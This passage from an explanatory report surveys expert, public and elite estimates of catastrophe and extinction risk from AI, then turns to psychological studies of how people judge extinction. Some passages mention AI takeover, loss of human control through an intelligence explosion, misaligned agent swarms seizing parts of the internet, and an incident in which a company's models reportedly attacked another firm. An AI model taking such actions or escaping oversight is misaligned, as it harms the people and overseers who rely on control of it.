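In the rapid scenario, the median expert gave a 15% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100. The institute also divided each expert's AI figure by the same expert's total. The median ratio was 67% in the rapid scenario and roughly 30% with slow progress.

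Dividing the medians, 10 by 15, also gives 67%, but the two calculations can give very different answers. Suppose three experts put a catastrophe from AI at 2%, 10% and 12%, and one from any cause at 15%, 50% and 13%. The medians are 10% and 15%, as in Wave 9, but the experts' own ratios are 13%, 20% and 92%, so the median ratio is only 20%. The results differ because the person who gives the median answer to one question may not give the median answer to the other. The two calculations agree when most people have similar ratios, or when the same person is in the middle each time. They agreed in Wave 9 perhaps partly because people favor round numbers such as 10 and 15. The median of individual ratios is the better measure of how much of the danger a typical expert attributes to AI.

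That share also depends on what counts as an AI catastrophe. Experts who gave AI a high share argued that it is becoming so involved in every other danger that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine, while those who gave it a low share saw nuclear war and pandemics as large risks in their own right. In Forecasting Research Institute's *AI-enabled biorisk memo*, for example, specialists in biology and biosecurity put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if language models reached certain capabilities. A forecaster could reasonably count the increase as AI risk, pathogen risk or both.

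Deaths are also a poor measure of lost control over the future. In the rapid scenario, the median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that two of today's eight largest democracies would become authoritarian by 2040, a political disaster that would not count towards the 10%.

### Smaller disasters

For catastrophe, the institute's summary of Wave 9 gives medians only for experts. It gives all three groups' medians for a much smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median probability was 70% among superforecasters, 62% among experts and 35% among the public.

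Superforecasters, who were far less worried than experts about extinction in 2022, were slightly more confident that AI would do serious damage. They evidently think AI is dangerous, but many of them consider a failed power grid far short of human extinction. Forecasters most often mentioned cyberattacks and errors in critical infrastructure as causes of the damage.

The public's 35% seems at odds with polls in which large majorities worry about AI. In Wave 8, conducted a month earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute found that 42% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters. The public was therefore the most pessimistic group about AI in general but the least likely to expect a disaster. Both views make sense if people dislike AI but doubt that it will become very powerful.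 Consistent with this explanation, the public expected AI to have less impact by 2040 than the other groups did. Its view had barely changed since the summer of 2025, while superforecasters had raised their expectations the most.

A different panel was much more alarmed. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that the 272 experts in a Delphi study gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. They responded in late 2025, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) puts the chance of AI gaining dangerous weapons capabilities or causing mass harm at one in five.

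These figures are hard to reconcile with Wave 9. Its experts gave a 62% chance of the smaller harm event by 2050, and a 25% chance that such an event, if it happened, would happen by 2031. This implies about a 15% chance by 2031, which is less than the Delphi panel gave to weapons and mass harm alone. Definitions explain some of the difference. MIT FutureTech's *Severity likelihood heatmap* shows that "catastrophic" could mean more than a million deaths, but also a total surveillance state or the collapse of public trust. The format may also have raised the figures, because people asked to divide 100 points among five levels of harm may feel that each level should get some. But much of the gap probably comes from whom the researchers asked, which is a reason to be wary of treating either set of figures as the view of experts in general.

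### Forecasting what has never happened

Forecasters usually start from how often something has happened before, and in the tournament they could do this for natural pandemics, which have centuries of records. Teams most commonly estimated that pandemics killing more than 1% of humanity within five years had occurred at a rate of 0.3% to 0.35% a year, which implies a 20% to 24% chance of one by 2100. The final medians were about a sixth of that for superforecasters (3.63%) and a third for biorisk experts (8.14%), mainly because they judged that vaccines and modern medicine had made the past a poor guide.

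Forecasters have less historical evidence for estimating the risk of nuclear war. Participants disagreed about whether to start from a rate of zero, because no nuclear catastrophe has occurred, or from one or two events in 77 years, counting the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. One team wrote that this choice alone could change the estimate tenfold or more. Forecasters do not even agree on which past events to count when estimating the risk of a takeover by superintelligent AI.

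It will also be hard to tell by 2100 who was right, because humanity will most likely survive whether the true probability of extinction is 3% or 0.38%. An accurate record on elections or oil prices is useful because it shows that a forecaster is careful and knows how to use evidence, but it doesn't show that the forecaster can distinguish between these two probabilities.

Comparisons between one person's answers are more trustworthy than the absolute figures. An expert who puts the risk from AI at 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid may be wrong about both numbers, but clearly believes that speed matters a great deal. Comparisons between people are less reliable because participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear war and pathogens. A 20% estimate for AI may partly reflect a general belief that the world is dangerous.

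Exact definitions make forecasts easier to check, but they can exclude events that readers care about. In Wave 9, the median expert and the median superforecaster gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. The order did not count because Anthropic had already released the models.

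The next large group of questions from the 2022 tournament resolves in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on superintelligence, will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, the experts will have been closer on the speed of AI progress. The two groups' dispute over extinction will remain largely open, however, because their estimates of that risk differed by a factor of six even among participants who assumed AGI by 2070.

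## What technologists, executives and politicians say and do

Company heads and politicians seldom make testable forecasts, so most evidence of their beliefs comes from what they sign, say and do. By the autumn of 2026, senior people at leading AI companies were saying publicly that AI could kill everyone, while their employers continued to build it. Fear, salesmanship and competition can all lead to this behavior.

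### What the signers agreed to

The best-known collective warning is the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, released in May 2023. It calls "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" a global priority alongside "other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed it, according to *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023). They included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and the researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

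Some signers had spent their careers on other dangers. Bill McKibben writes about climate change, Alan Robock is a climate scientist, and Angela Kane was the United Nations' High Representative for Disarmament Affairs. Their signatures deserve extra weight because they don't run AI companies and their own causes compete with AI for attention. But the one-sentence statement contains no probability or specific request, so signing it committed an executive to very little.

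In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute launched a statement that asked for much more. It called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supported building it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported over 50,000 signatures. Hinton and Bengio signed again, as did Steve Bannon, a former aide to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. The announcement names many prominent signers, but no head of a leading AI company.

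Signers also had different reasons. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said the proposal demanded adequate safety measures for a technology that its own developers think might cause extinction. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt objected to AI that grooms children and serves advertisements. The institute's announcement lists extinction last among its concerns, after lost jobs, lost freedoms and threats to national security.

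Employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. The signers saw a real risk that AI would improve faster than people could understand or control it (text reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said they didn't want a pause (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

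Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed the letter. It had 1,134 signers when the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied the list on the first day, and 1,324 a few days later, according to Willison (2026). According to a count that Mowshowitz quotes, signers made up 9.8% of the staff at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind. The staff totals are rough because they came from LinkedIn. Staff who did not sign may have disagreed with the letter, but many may never have seen it or may work in jobs far from research.

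The letter also never mentions extinction. Mowshowitz thinks the vagueness was deliberate and wise, because it let people sign without endorsing a particular view of the danger. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the race to superintelligence, called the wording soft-pedalling and complained that "emerging risks" could mean anything from today's break-ins to machines that replace humanity. The signers' own comments vary widely. Dean Ball of OpenAI didn't know whether slowing down would ever be necessary, while his colleague Leo Gao thought people had to coordinate a slowdown to survive.

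On the first day, 267 people signed anonymously. They got no public credit, so vanity or marketing is a poor explanation for their signing, though they also took little personal risk.

### The odds individuals gave in 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that AI developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the end of the decade. He was describing his colleagues' beliefs and gave no probability. He later told CNN that current models pose no risk of extinction, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*. He fears a future system that improves itself faster than people can supervise it.

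Evan Hubinger leads research at Anthropic on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. The next day, he put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* reports. Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* adds that his figure assumes no stronger regulation or coordinated slowdown, but the post that CBS News quotes contains no such condition. The difference matters because someone who expects regulation to work could think the risk is high without it but much lower overall.

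Paul Christiano, a safety researcher and former US government official, joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in the same week. He wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that he saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". He feared an intelligence explosion once AI could fully automate AI research, which he thought might take from several months to several years. By 17 November, he put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10%, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026).

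NDTV reports that Hinton told the BBC a 10% chance of AI killing all humans, potentially within a decade, did not seem unreasonable to him. He was agreeing that the figure was reasonable, which is a weaker claim than giving it as his own best estimate. MIRI's *The Problem* gives the highest figure.

| Person or group | Event | Time span or condition | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | Within ten years | More than 10% |
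| Hinton | AI kills all humans | Potentially within ten years | 10% "doesn't seem unreasonable" |
| Christiano | AI takeover | Next year | About 10% |
| MIRI's research leadership | Human extinction | Without an aggressive policy response soon | Upward of 90% |

Three of these people mention 10%, but Christiano's estimate is by far the most alarming as an annual rate. Spread evenly over ten years, a 10% risk would be about 1% a year, a tenth of his figure. A steady 10% a year would add up to 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, over a decade. He may well expect the danger to be concentrated in a short period, so it would be wrong to attribute the 65% to him. A takeover is also a broader event than the death of everyone. Raj's *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks* summarizes Christiano's September statement and reports his view that permanent loss of control could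 lead to the deaths of "most people".

Company heads have been more guarded. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei wrote that the world was "considerably closer to real danger" than in 2023, but said he was not claiming that disaster was even likely. His September essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", described a smaller disaster more specifically. Rai's *Dario Amodei to Sam Altman* reports that he thought a more capable swarm of misaligned agents could seize large parts of the internet within six to twelve months and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Altman told the UN Security Council that he feared both a loss of human control and a concentration of power in one company, person or country. Hassabis called the break-ins early warning shots.

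Coxon says that executives choose sensible-sounding words for the press and express more fear in private. His former colleague Samuel Marks wrote that more senior AI developers tend to be more concerned, according to *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026). If both are right, public statements understate how afraid senior people in AI are. But both are describing private conversations, and people may talk more openly about doom with colleagues they expect to agree.

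Elon Musk's position is hard to infer from his actions. He signed the March 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause on the most advanced models, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI joins Anthropic in call for international AI watchdog*, and announced his own AI company, xAI, four months later. In his account of the 2026 letter, Mowshowitz names xAI, by then part of SpaceX, as the one company conspicuously missing from the signers.

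### Those who reject or play down the danger

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has long been the best-known critic of the takeover scenario. In a 2019 essay with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, he argued that intelligence does not by itself produce a wish to dominate. Evolution gave animals a drive to survive and compete, but engineers need not build that drive into machines. Critics of this argument usually reply that almost any goal gives a system a reason to avoid being switched off, even if the system did not evolve. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), LeCun calls capture and centralised control of AI the biggest danger, because people will get nearly all their information through AI.

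Altman and Bengio also fear concentrated power, so both camps share that worry. The camps disagree about whether to fear a machine takeover as well, and about the remedy. Someone who mainly fears central control may think strict licensing of advanced AI would add to it.

Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, praised Coxon for his courage but doubted his predictions and called it irresponsible to predict armageddon, according to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*. In 2017, Mark Zuckerberg similarly called doomsday talk about AI "pretty irresponsible". Both men have a commercial interest in rapid AI development, as do Amodei and Altman. Calling a prediction irresponsible is an objection to making it in public and doesn't show that it's false.

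Another critic, Heidy Khlaaf, a researcher at the AI Now Institute and former safety specialist at OpenAI, thinks people often discuss extinction without quantifiable evidence, according to Mediafax's *De la accidente nucleare la pierderea locurilor de muncă*. But she warns that models used in operating nuclear systems could cause catastrophic failures, and wants engineers to assess such concrete dangers rigorously.

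Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, argued in 2023 that unreliable AI could do great harm without being superintelligent, once companies deployed it widely or criminals got hold of it. He doubted that language models would lead to human-level intelligence, but he signed that year's pause letter. Support for a slowdown is therefore poor evidence that someone expects AI to cause human extinction.

Business leaders outside AI may be more sceptical than those inside it. At a Yale summit in June 2023, 42% of 119 chief executives said AI had the potential to destroy humanity within five or ten years, while 58% said this could never happen and they weren't worried. Attendees at one event aren't a representative sample of chief executives, and "potential" could include a very small chance. Not all later warnings from elites have been about extinction. In July 2026, more than 200 economists, AI researchers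 and executives urged governments to prepare for an economic transformation larger and faster than the Industrial Revolution, according to CMS's *'We Must Act Now'* (2026).

### What the companies did

Silicon Valley ignored the March 2023 letter's call for a six-month halt, according to Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025). Three years later, OpenAI stopped some of its training. Altman said the Hugging Face incident had forced it to, and that the world might have to "pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI also deactivated and encrypted the unreleased model involved in the attack.

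The pauses delayed OpenAI in a close race, so they are better evidence of concern than a signature. But they followed a known security failure, and a company that cared only about lawsuits and its reputation would probably also have stopped to find out why its models had attacked another firm. A pause before anything had gone wrong would be stronger evidence that the company feared a future catastrophe.

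Companies withheld some AI models in 2026 because of government requirements, so these cases are not evidence that the companies themselves were cautious. Anthropic suspended two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls. Officials also made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and offer it in restricted tiers.

In February 2026, however, Anthropic removed its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic and OpenAI have also continued trying to automate AI research, which the July letter presents as the main danger. Altman and his chief scientist wrote, in a post quoted by Gizmodo, that AI systems might be doing "a significant fraction" of OpenAI's research by March 2028, which they presented as a goal.

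### Fear, marketing, regulation or a race

Critics have suspected from the beginning that the warnings are a sales pitch. The Los Angeles Times asked in the headline of *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) whether the first statement was a marketing ploy, since a product that could end the world must be powerful. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argues that presenting AI as a choice between apocalypse and redemption distracts from data centres and AI weapons while executives get rich.

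Marketing can't explain why McKibben or Kane signed, and it is a poor explanation for Coxon's actions. He left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares in the company would have vested. However, he still holds shares in OpenAI and told his interviewer that he had never personally seen Anthropic compromise on safety, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*. Talking Points Memo's *Inside a Perfect Storm* reports a strong sense among observers that earlier warnings were part of the hype, but finds that people reacted very differently to Coxon's.

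A warning is stronger evidence of fear when someone who isn't afraid would be less likely to give it. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that an executive is truly afraid. If 90% of frightened executives and 60% of unafraid ones would sign a statement that requires no sacrifice, a signature raises that probability only to 60%. If 10% of frightened executives and 1% of unafraid ones would give up valuable shares, doing so raises it to about 91%. Coxon's resignation is therefore strong evidence that Coxon is afraid, but much weaker evidence about Amodei, who faced different choices.

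TVW reports that some sceptics also suspect large companies of wanting rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow. Some AI boosters described Coxon's exit as part of a coordinated plot to obtain such rules. Members of the AI safety community did advise him and spread his message, but he says he had already decided to leave. Anthropic's position on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, shows how hard it is to identify motives. The company did not sign a public letter supporting such models and warned that criminals and authoritarian governments could misuse powerful AI, although it says it has never advocated a ban. Safety concerns and commercial interest would each explain these actions, because open models may be dangerous and also compete with Anthropic's products.

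Companies may also be afraid but see no way to stop unless others do too. Axios compares their position to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would be better off if they cooperated. Coxon similarly describes Anthropic as a company that understands the stakes but trusts nobody else to act responsibly.

Suppose the head of a laboratory puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% if a careless rival builds superintelligence first, 15% if her own laboratory does, and 5% if everyone slows down. She stays in the race because quitting alone would raise the risk from 15% to 20%, although she would much prefer that everyone slow down. Both her fear and her ambition to win are sincere. But anyone who owns part of a laboratory has a strong financial reason to believe it is the safest, and every competitor can believe this about their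 own laboratory, though at most one can be right.

One person can also have several of these motives, so it is useful to ask how much each contributes. Internal messages would help, because if the warnings are marketing, people should express less fear in private than in public, whereas Coxon reports that they express more. An anonymous survey of staff, broken down by seniority, could check Marks's claim. One could test the regulatory motive by checking whether companies support rules that would hurt them more than their smaller rivals. Support for a general slowdown would be harder to interpret, because a slowdown would bind the leaders first but might also preserve their lead.

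The claim that competition keeps companies from slowing down has the clearest test. If competition is a company's only reason for continuing, it should slow down once its rivals agree to do the same and outsiders can verify that they have. Within days of Coxon's resignation, the heads of rival laboratories agreed that it was time to slow development. If a company then refused a verifiable agreement or demanded endless exceptions, its earlier explanation would look like an excuse.

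### Politicians

Trump said in September that a "strong and smart" president was the only guardrail the United States needed. He emphasises beating China, has signed executive orders to limit state regulation, and chose a voluntary arrangement in which intelligence agencies screen advanced models before release. The White House accord that he and technology executives signed that month is also voluntary. A senior Pentagon official dismissed the extinction warnings as a "doom loop". China's government also dismissed the American executives' concerns, calling them "fearmongering".

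Although Trump rejected limits on AI in principle, his administration was restricting advanced models case by case in the same summer, including the Anthropic and OpenAI models whose release it held up. Nolan describes a policy with few rules and little transparency. The restrictions suggest that officials took at least some dangers of AI seriously, but the use of export controls suggests they worried more about foreign access and national security than about extinction.

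Lawmakers behind three state laws on advanced AI went further in a September 2026 letter, calling the recent incidents "a warning shot to us all" (New York State Assembly, 2026). They urged the companies to coordinate the pace of development, which they thought was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. These lawmakers had already passed AI safety laws, so they don't represent politicians in general, just as AI safety specialists don't represent AI researchers in general.

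Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, signed the 2023 statement. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a bill to ban superintelligence and has shared a forum with Bannon, who agrees with him on little else. Their alliance shows that the concern exists at both ends of American politics, but it doesn't show how common the concern is at either end.

Democrats had no agreed position on AI before the November 2026 elections. According to *AI Tech Brief*, one senior House Democrat called for a freeze on data centre construction, while Josh Gottheimer, a moderate, wanted the country to keep building infrastructure to lead. Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, complained that the party was "in the wilderness" on AI and urged it not to let the industry's money silence it. Many senior Democrats privately saw no advantage in proposing legislation on advanced AI until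 the next Congress, when they expected to control the House. They may have delayed because they doubted the danger, but politicians who were very worried might also wait for a majority that could pass a law.

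## Psychological studies of how people judge human extinction

Polls measure how worried people are about extinction but seldom show the reasoning behind their answers. Psychologists investigate that reasoning by giving people slightly different versions of a question and comparing the answers. Most of their studies are about extinction from any cause and mention AI only as an example, if at all. They can therefore help explain attitudes to AI risk but don't measure them.

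### Everyone or nearly everyone

*The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) surveyed about 2,500 people in Britain and the United States. Most of them considered a thought experiment adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, with three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills 100%. Most of these participants ranked the outcomes in that order, from best to worst. Those who did then said whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dead or between 80% and 100% dead.

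How much worse extinction seems than a catastrophe that kills 80% of people depends on what people think is bad about extinction. In a world of eight billion, such a catastrophe causes 6.4 billion deaths, and killing everyone adds another 1.6 billion. Anyone who only counts deaths will find the difference between no catastrophe and 80% dead four times as large as the difference between 80% dead and extinction. But the survivors could have children and rebuild, whereas extinction also ends everything humanity might have done later. Parfit thought this loss made the difference between near-extinction and extinction greater than the difference between no catastrophe and near-extinction, and he expected most people to disagree.

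In a study by Schubert and colleagues, participants compared three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills most people, and human extinction. Only 23% of the British participants and 19% of the Americans judged the step from the catastrophe to extinction to be the greater loss, which the study calls finding extinction "uniquely bad". The share was higher among participants who saw altered versions of the scenario.

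| Version of the scenario | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| The catastrophe kills people | 23% | 19% |
| It kills zebras instead | 44% | 35% |
| It leaves people unable to have children instead of killing them | 47% | 29% |
| It kills people, and participants read a reminder about the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| It kills people, but humanity goes on to a far better future unless everyone dies | 77% | 67% |

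The zebra and infertility versions tested whether sympathy for the victims distracts people from the loss of the species. The results suggest it does, although the American rise in the infertility version was small enough to be due to chance. The reminder about long-term consequences roughly doubled the share in both countries, so many people had apparently overlooked the distant future rather than dismissed it. Participants may also have inferred from the reminder which answer the researchers expected.

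The last version changed two things at once. It described a world without war, crime or sadness, and it specified that the survivors would recover, which readers of the original version could reasonably doubt. The high figures of 77% and 67% therefore can't be attributed only to the quality of the future described.

The percentages exclude people who ranked the outcomes in some other order, and the number of these people varied between versions. But if everyone who saw each scenario is counted, the reminder still raises the British share from 19% to 39%.

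People who work to prevent extinction answer very differently. Schubert and colleagues recruited some through an effective altruism newsletter and social media groups, and kept only those who named existential risk as their most important cause. Of the 28 who saw the original version and ranked the outcomes in the expected order, 24 found extinction uniquely bad. This belief may draw people to the cause, or they may learn it from others after joining.

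This difference in values could affect which danger a person puts first. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. Someone who accepted those figures and mainly counted deaths might give priority to nuclear war, while someone who accepted them but found extinction uniquely bad would probably choose AI.

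### How likely would be likely enough

Schubert and colleagues asked 183 Americans about government funding. On average, respondents considered work on extinction risk somewhat more important than areas such as education and health care. Matthew Coleman and colleagues found a different order when they had people rank the issues. Their paper *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* reports five studies, conducted between July 2022 and March 2024, of why people who think extinction is bad and preventable don't rank it first.

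In the first study, 69% of 185 Americans said extinction within a century would be bad, 25% said it would be neither good nor bad, and about 6% said it would be good. Nearly all (92%) thought humanity could do something to reduce the risk. Their median estimate of the probability of extinction in the next 100 years was 5%. When asked how likely extinction would have to be for preventing it to become the highest priority of governments and society, they gave a median answer of 30%. Coleman and colleagues call this the required likelihood. For 71% of participants, it was higher than their own estimate of the probability of extinction, which implies that they did not think extinction was likely enough for preventing it to be the highest priority.

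Yet 63% of the same sample agreed that reducing extinction risk should be the very highest priority. Since 71% gave numbers that contradicted this statement, at least a third of participants must have done both. The statement was easy to agree with because the question didn't mention anything else that would have to wait.

In the second study, 143 people in China answered similar questions. Their median estimate was 15%, and their median required likelihood was 40%. The researchers had expected lower Chinese estimates because earlier work suggested that people in collectivist societies may worry less about technology and feel more optimistic about the future. Neither figure differed significantly from the American sample's. The samples were also small, a different firm recruited the Chinese participants seven months later, and 59 of the 202 people it recruited failed an attention check. These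 figures are not enough to conclude that people in China are more pessimistic.

In March 2024, 251 Americans ranked eight issues by importance. On average they put extinction sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, but ahead of transport and car crashes. They disagreed considerably about extinction. The standard deviation of its rank, a measure of how widely answers are spread, was 2.7 places, compared with about 2.3 if everyone had ranked it at random. Many people therefore probably ranked extinction near the top, and even more ranked it near the bottom.

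### Changing the numbers without changing the priorities

The other two studies tested whether changing how people reason would change their priorities. In January 2023, Coleman and colleagues divided 1,000 Americans into two groups. One group first considered a danger that would kill everyone in a city of a million people, and said how probable it would have to be to become the top priority. Both groups then answered the same question about a danger to all of humanity. The researchers hoped that considering the city first would help people notice how much larger the danger to humanity was.

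As intended, the prompt about the city lowered the median required likelihood for humanity, from 20% to 9.5%. But when both groups weighed extinction prevention against healthcare, education and three other issues on a scale from −3 to +3, the averages were 0.54 without the prompt and 0.64 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

In March 2023, another 568 Americans took part in a study of training in expected value, the method of weighing each possible outcome by its probability. About half completed a 10-to-15-minute course with exercises on cases such as an unlikely volcanic eruption that could kill thousands. Most learned the method, and 85% solved at least two of the three practice problems. However, the trained and untrained groups hardly differed in their required likelihood (20% and 22%, respectively) or their priorities. The training mainly changed estimates of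 the probability of extinction this century, with a median of 5% in the trained group and 12% in the untrained group. Practising on unlikely disasters may have lowered the trained group's estimates. Examples of rare events helped to lower estimates far more in the experiment by Karger and colleagues.

These results suggest that people don't set priorities by comparing their estimate of a danger with a fixed threshold. A person who says 30% may mean "much more likely than it is now", and may have chosen the number to fit a priority they already held. This would also explain why, in The Argument's poll, voters who thought extinction from AI likely were hardly more inclined than other voters to treat AI as a leading issue.

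The experiment with the city is weaker evidence than it seems. The prompt lowered the share of people whose required likelihood of extinction was higher than their own estimate, but only from 75% to 63%, so about one person in eight had a new reason to put extinction first. If each of them had moved one point towards extinction prevention, the average would have risen by about 0.12. The actual rise was 0.10, and the study was too small to distinguish a change of that size from no change.

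Coleman and colleagues consider it plausible that priorities are relatively fixed, but priorities may depend more on the questionnaire than this implies. The untrained group in the last study averaged −0.68, while the unprompted group two months earlier averaged 0.54 on what appears to be the same scale. This gap is much larger than any effect of the prompt or the training. The order of the questions may have mattered, because people estimated the probability of extinction before stating their priorities in the later study and after stating them in the earlier one.

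There are also good reasons for putting healthcare first that the studies did not measure. Some people may think relieving existing suffering is more important. Others may believe that governments could reduce the risk of extinction in principle but doubt that anyone knows how.

### Dread, novelty and memory

Research on why some dangers frighten people more than others began long before modern AI. Psychologists asked people to rate hazards such as nuclear power on overall risk and on other qualities, including whether exposure was voluntary and how well the danger was understood. In *Perception of Risk*, Slovic (1987) described two main groups of qualities: dread, which is higher for dangers that seem uncontrollable and could kill many people at once, and unfamiliarity, which is higher for dangers that are new, hard to observe or poorly understood. Nieman Reports' *Understanding Factors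 of Risk Perception* gives the example of heart disease, which kills far more people than plane crashes but causes less fear because the deaths happen one at a time.

A superintelligence that escapes control seems to have both sets of qualities. It would be new, hard to understand and possibly fatal to everyone, so Slovic's work suggests that people would fear it intensely. Yet in YouGov's 2023 poll, fewer people were concerned about extinction from AI than from nuclear weapons.

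One possible explanation is the availability heuristic: people often judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples. They have seen pictures of Hiroshima but have no comparable memory of an AI catastrophe. Unfamiliarity may therefore make AI more frightening to those who consider it, and people less likely to think of it at all. That would fit the low share of British respondents who named AI without being given a list.

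### Errors that lower the estimate, and errors that raise it

In *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks*, published as a book chapter in 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2006) described how many known errors in human judgement could affect how people think about catastrophes. He has since co-written *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which warns against building superintelligence. Most of his 2006 examples explain why people might worry too little, but several of the same errors could make them worry too much.

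People often judge how likely an event is by how easily they can recall examples. This availability heuristic can lower estimates of extinction risk because nobody remembers a human extinction. Yudkowsky compares this with people on flood plains, who tend to treat the worst flood they have experienced as the worst possible. Dams can make them less cautious by preventing small floods.

People also underestimate the chance that at least one of several things will happen. If humanity faced seven independent dangers, each with a 10% chance of striking, the chance of at least one disaster would be 1 − 0.9⁷, or 52%, which is higher than most people would guess. Extinction could likewise come from any of several causes, so someone who considers each and finds it unlikely may still underestimate the total risk. People may also search harder for reasons to expect survival than for reasons to expect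 disaster, because extinction is so unpleasant to think about.

Adding detail to a scenario can raise people's estimates of its probability. In an experiment Yudkowsky describes, one group of professional forecasters estimated the probability of a Russian invasion of Poland followed by a break in relations between Washington and Moscow. Another group estimated the probability of the break alone and gave a lower figure. Each extra step in an account of an AI takeover makes the account less probable, but may also make it easier to picture and therefore more convincing. Detailed reassurances have the same weakness. An argument that humanity is safe fails if it depends on a treaty holding, inspectors doing their job and a technical defence working, and any one of these does not happen.

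News coverage can also raise estimates. Another study found that people's errors about how often various causes of death occur correlated with the space two newspapers gave to those causes, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.89. Similarly, people who read about the Hugging Face break-in all summer may have judged an AI catastrophe more likely than the incident justified. Films can raise estimates if viewers half-remember *The Terminator* as if it had happened, or lower them if viewers expect a hero to save the world at the last minute. *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, the study of campaign messages, raises the possibility that films also make the whole subject seem unserious.

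Some other errors have no fixed direction:

- People stay too close to the first number they see. In a famous experiment, a wheel of fortune stopped at 15 or 65 before people estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The median answers were 25% and 45%. A survey respondent who has just read that researchers put the risk from AI at 10% may likewise stay near 10%.
- A general liking or dislike for a technology affects judgements of both its benefits and its risks. When researchers gave people information only about benefits, their view of the risks changed too. A general souring on AI among American liberals could therefore have raised their fear of extinction too. Enthusiasm for AI could equally make people in the industry underestimate the danger.
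- People are far too sure of their estimates. In one test, they gave ranges that they were 98% certain contained the right answer to a factual question. They should have been wrong about 20 times in 1,000, but they were wrong 426 times. Extremely low and extremely high values of P(doom) both deserve suspicion for this reason, unless a well-tested model supports them.

Two other effects on Yudkowsky's list concern how people respond to a danger more than how likely it is. Scope neglect is the tendency to care little about the size of a problem. Three groups said how much extra tax they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds, and their average answers were $80, $78 and $88. The bystander effect appeared in an experiment in which smoke entered a room. Of the people who were alone, 75% reported it, compared with 10% of those sitting with two actors who ignored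 it. A person who sees governments and companies carrying on as usual may conclude that AI can't be an emergency.

No one has measured how strongly each of these errors affects beliefs about AI, so we cannot add them up and say whether the public's estimates are too high or too low.

### Causes of a belief and reasons for it

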